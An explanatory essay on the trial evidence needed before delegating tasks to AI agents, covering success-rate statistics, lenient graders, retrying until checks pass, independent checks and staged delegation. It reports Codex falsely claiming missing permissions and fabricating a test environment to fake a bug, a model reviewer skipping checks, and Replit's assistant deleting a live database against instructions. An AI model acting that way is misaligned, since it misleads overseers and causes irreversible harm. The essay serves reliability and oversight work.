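The success rate has to come from a trial. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would complete 59 tasks in a row with probability 0.95^59, or 4.8%, and a worse agent would do so less often. Fifty-nine successes without a failure therefore support a success rate of at least 95%, at 95% confidence. The numbers in the table are totals, so the 93 tasks include the one that failed.

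| Success rate to support | Tasks needed with no failures | Tasks needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of tasks an agent must complete without failure to rule out a given failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate. The tasks need to be different from one another and sampled from the work the agent will do, because repeated runs of a single task support a claim about that task only.

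A trial that allows no failures often rejects a good agent. An agent that succeeds on 99% of tasks has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 tasks. A trial planned with 93 tasks and one allowed failure would reject that agent only 24% of the time.

The company needs to choose the rule before it sees any results. If it runs another 59-task trial with new tasks whenever the agent fails one, an agent with a success rate of exactly 95% has a 39% chance of passing within ten trials.

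Picking out the tasks that an agent did well has a similar effect. Lijo simulated 200 tasks, each with a true success rate of 80%, and ran each one ten times. About 38% of the tasks succeeded at least nine times, and their average success rate in those runs was 93%. In new runs, it would be 80%. A company that plans to delegate only the tasks an agent solved every time should first test those tasks again.

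A run of trials without a failure can also show when checking is no longer worthwhile. In the invented case with a $5,000 loss, the $60 check pays for itself if the agent fails more than about 1.4% of the time. Showing that the failure rate is lower than that would take just over 200 successes in a row.

Lijo reports a real example in which Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short briefs containing figures from companies' financial reports. A full check took 27 minutes and a wrong figure cost 600, so at Lijo's prices checking was worth the money only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. Ruling out an error rate that high takes 67 briefs without an error, and Haiku wrote 140. But those briefs covered only 20 sets of reports, so they were not 140 independent trials. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed Haiku's briefs and corrected nothing, and using both models cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet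 write the briefs alone.

### From a successful trial to delegation

The argument from a clean trial to delegation has four premises:

1. The trial tasks resemble the future work.
2. The grades are right.
3. Failures are independent of each other.
4. The system will not change.

If all four are true, 59 successes are good evidence that the agent will succeed on at least 95% of future tasks.

Trial tasks are often easier than the real work, because people pick tasks with clear instructions and known answers. Choosing recent jobs at random avoids this but can still miss rare kinds of work. A type of job that makes up 2% of the total has a 30% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 59. People may also start delegating harder tasks once an agent has done well, as OpenAI's researchers did in 2026.

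Grading errors can hide failures. The tests in SWE-bench Verified may accept up to 44% of a leading agent's wrong patches, by the estimate given earlier. If a company's grader were that lenient, 59 passes would support a true success rate of only 91%.

Failures often have a common cause. An agent that misunderstands how a company stores dates may get every task that involves dates wrong, so 59 tasks from one project amount to fewer than 59 independent tests. Losses can also arrive together. An agent that fails 1% of the time might fail at one job in every hundred, or at every job on one day in a hundred. The cost formula gives the same average for both, but a company that could absorb one loss might not survive a whole day of them.

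Checks can share causes of error. Two checks that each miss 10% of failures will together miss 1% only if their errors are unrelated. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), the errors are likely to be related, because the checks may rely on the same faulty input and the same people may have written them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of the eight language models acting as judges.

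Updates from model providers can change the system without the company doing anything. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which Rabanser and four colleagues sent to CAISI, warns that an update can make an agent less reliable even if its accuracy stays the same.

The people or models that check the work are part of the system too, and they may check less once they trust the agent. Lijo planted wrong figures in 30% of a set of briefs and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review them. When the instructions gave the true error rate, Claude looked up at least some figures in every review, and no errors got through. When they said 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure.

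That experiment tested one model, not people, but there is reason to expect something similar from employees. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show mathematically that a worker can rationally check too little if their incentives differ from their employer's. For example, an employee who spends an hour on a check may bear little of the loss from a missed failure. People may therefore catch a smaller share of failures in everyday use than in a careful trial.

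### Retrying until the check accepts

Running an agent again until its work passes a check can produce more accepted results without making them more reliable. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and the check accepts all correct results and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 first attempts, the check accepts 50 correct results and 10 wrong ones, so one in six accepted results is wrong. If the agent retries the 40 rejected tasks, the check accepts another 20 correct results and 4 wrong ones, so the share of wrong results is still one in six.

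Retries do complete more tasks. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks with a correct accepted result rises from 50% to 83%, and the share with a wrong one rises from 10% to 17%. But each accepted result is no more trustworthy than before. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument about programs checked by tests, and Iyengar gives an exact formula:

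chance of a correct accepted result within N attempts = (a / s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all. In the example, a is 0.5 and s is 0.6. As N grows, the result approaches a / s, or 83%, but never exceeds it.

The one-in-six figure assumes that all tasks are equally hard for the agent. If some are harder, retries make the accepted work less trustworthy. Suppose the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. It still succeeds half the time, and one in six accepted results is still wrong after one attempt. But each further attempt at a task it can't do is another chance for the check to accept a wrong result. *Bounded Loops* gives the chance of accepting a wrong result within m attempts as 1 − (1 − α)^m, where α is the chance of the check accepting a single wrong result.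 If α is 20%, that chance is 67% within five attempts, and 40% of all accepted results are wrong.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in mathematics problems. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic check had accepted. They found that 28% of the accepted answers were wrong when it took two attempts to get both an accepted and a rejected answer, and 49% were wrong when it took five to eight. A company should therefore record how many attempts each result took and look more closely at those that passed only after several attempts.

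Stroebl and colleagues calculated the best number of attempts to allow a model when accepting a wrong program does harm. Even if computing were free, it was often below ten. For weak models it was sometimes zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all.

Asking an agent to correct its work can also make it worse. According to *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), a round of checking and correcting helps only if the agent fixes more steps than it breaks. Suppose an agent gets 95% of steps right. The check flags 80% of the wrong steps, and the agent fixes half of those, which adds 2 percentage points. But if the check also flags 10% of the correct steps, and the agent breaks 30% of those, it loses 2.85 points. The success rate per step falls to about 94%.

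Retries are even riskier when the agent acts on the outside world. A payment request that times out may have gone through, so sending it again could charge the customer twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) compared agents that retried after every error with agents that first checked whether the action had already happened. Checking first greatly reduced duplicate actions. An agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that checked and then retried if needed.

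### A check that the agent cannot control

An agent's evidence that it has succeeded may be as wrong as its work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named several changes that could not have been responsible, then one that looked plausible. When Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that it had written a test confirming its answer.

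Luu then asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely said it lacked the necessary permissions and offered a recording made in an automated browser instead. The video showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried the two versions by hand, the bug did not behave as it did in the video, because Codex had built an artificial environment that produced the expected failure.

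The agent controlled both the test report and the video, so they were not separate pieces of evidence, although they looked like it. A second reviewer who watched the video would have made the same mistake as the first. Luu's manual test exposed the fabrication because it ran the real program in an environment that Codex had not built.

A check is independent if it relies on evidence the agent can't influence. Tests that the agent can't read or edit qualify if they run on a clean copy of the code. So does comparing a reported figure with the original document, or looking in the company's records for a refund the agent says it made. A review by a different model is not independent if that model reads only the agent's summary.

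Luu still found Codex worth using. The next change it suggested was the right one, and it had saved a lot of time despite the fabrication. The mistake did little harm because Luu checked before acting on it.

### How reliable an agent has to be

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can stop a bad one before it does harm, so moderate reliability may be enough. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when nobody reviews its work. The researchers suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves the test environment. Princeton University's response says that agents will probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for autonomous work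 in critical infrastructure or where failure could be catastrophic.

The cost formula shows when such high figures make sense. Without a check on the work, delegating saves money on average only if the failure rate is below the saving per task (the human's cost minus the agent's) divided by the loss from a failure. In the invented case, the saving is $390, so a $5,000 loss requires a success rate of about 92%, a $20,000 loss 98%, a $390,000 loss 99.9%, and a $39 million loss 99.999%. If a single failure could ruin the company or kill someone, the requirement should be stricter still, because average cost is the wrong basis for that decision.

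Few organisations could confirm 99.999% reliability with a trial, since that would take about 300,000 tasks without a failure. They would need safeguards that limit the damage from failures, or a machine-checked proof where the task allows one.

Other writers care less about the agent's reliability than about whether checks are cheap and the work can be undone. If a missed failure costs no more than redoing the task, delegating pays whenever the success rate is above the combined cost of the agent and the check, divided by the human cost. In the invented case this is 70 / 400, or 17.5%. Luu is fairly comfortable releasing large amounts of agent-written code without human review if automatic testing is very thorough. Luu formed this view during a decade at a chip designer, where about 1,000 machines constantly generated and ran tests and nobody reviewed code by default. Luu rates the results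 above those of any review-based process, but this is one person's experience.

Lijo's mathematical model also supports making checks quicker. In the model, a reviewer keeps checking only while it is worth the time. When the agent improves, the reviewer checks less, so the work gets faster, but the share of faults that go undetected stays the same until the reviewer stops checking altogether. Making faults easier to find reduces that share.

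This approach fails when checking takes a long time or the damage is permanent. In *GDPval*, a review took 109 minutes, 27% of the time a professional needed for the whole task. No one can unsend an email with confidential data. A programmer can undo a faulty change to billing software in seconds, but if nobody notices it for three months, customers will already have received wrong invoices.

The two positions therefore suit different work. A programmer who wants a draft of an internal tool can use an agent that fails half the time, while a company that lets an agent issue refunds unsupervised needs a strict threshold. The harm a missed failure could do is a better guide to how strict the threshold should be than autonomy alone, because even an unsupervised agent can do little damage if it only sorts copies of old photographs.

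### What an audit trail should contain

Ganhotra is concerned with the evidence buyers see before they run any trial. He imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, unaware of the benchmark's faults. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail." The trail should explain how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, what the tests require that the instructions don't mention, what the evaluators did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the publisher should report a separate score for it. Ganhotra wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks.

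Even a careful audit can omit details that outsiders need. OpenAI reported that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken but, as Ganhotra points out, did not publish its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't use the audit to recalculate a model's score on only the sound tasks.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) audits SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of software development. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that the agent could not infer. Groups of tests with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. Ding released the audit, corrected lists of tests, and the missing details. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the agents but shifted their scores on individual projects.

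An audit trail helps a buyer decide which agents to try and how far to trust their scores. It can't show whether an agent will succeed in the buyer's own codebase, so it doesn't replace a trial. The buyer should keep the same records for its own trial, or it won't be able to tell later whether a changed result comes from the agent, the tasks or the grader.

### Delegating in stages

A company can collect evidence gradually and give the agent more freedom as the results justify it. It should start with a random sample of its own recent jobs and keep the original wording of the requests. Before giving the agent any of these tasks, the company should estimate how much harm a missed failure would do, prepare the grader, and test the grader on solutions of known quality, as in ExpertCrowd-SWE.

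The agent should then run each task several times, starting from a clean copy of the data each time. Five runs per task, as in Princeton University's protocol, are enough to separate many of the tasks the agent does dependably from those it does only sometimes. The protocol also measures the agent's robustness, calibration and rule-breaking. These runs help the company choose which kinds of work to delegate. To support a claim about a specific success rate, the company then needs to test the agent on a separate set of new tasks, as large as the table of trial sizes requires.

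In the next stage, the agent does real work and a person reviews all of it before it takes effect. This shows how long checking takes and what people delegate in practice. The company can measure the catch rate by planting known faults in some of the work, but it needs a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 70% to 97%. In the invented case with a $5,000 loss, delegating costs $426 at the lower end of that range and $178 at the upper end, so 20 planted faults would not be enough to decide whether to delegate. Lijo also warns that planted faults can make a check look better than it is.

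When the agent starts to act without full review, its permissions should limit the loss. It can work on a separate copy of the code, with a spending limit, no right to delete data, and a tested way to undo its changes. Instructions alone are not enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which the AI assistant on the programming platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Limiting permissions can also make delegation worthwhile even if the agent does not improve. If the limits reduce the largest possible loss in the invented case from $20,000 to $5,000, the expected cost falls from $542 to $242.

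Reviewers should continue to check a random sample of the work, and every task where a missed failure would do serious damage. A small sample reveals problems slowly. If the failure rate rises to 10%, and reviewers check one task in ten and catch 90% of the failures they see, the agent will complete about 110 tasks on average before they catch a failure. The company should also record each serious failure and its cause, as airlines do, so that it can fix the cause and add a similar task to its tests.

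The company should repeat the trial whenever the model, its effort setting or the harness changes, and at regular intervals in case a provider has changed something without notice. The old and new versions should attempt the same tasks, including some new ones to guard against overfitting. The old version's results don't count towards the 59 or 299 successes the new version needs. Until the new version has passed, a person should review all of its work again.
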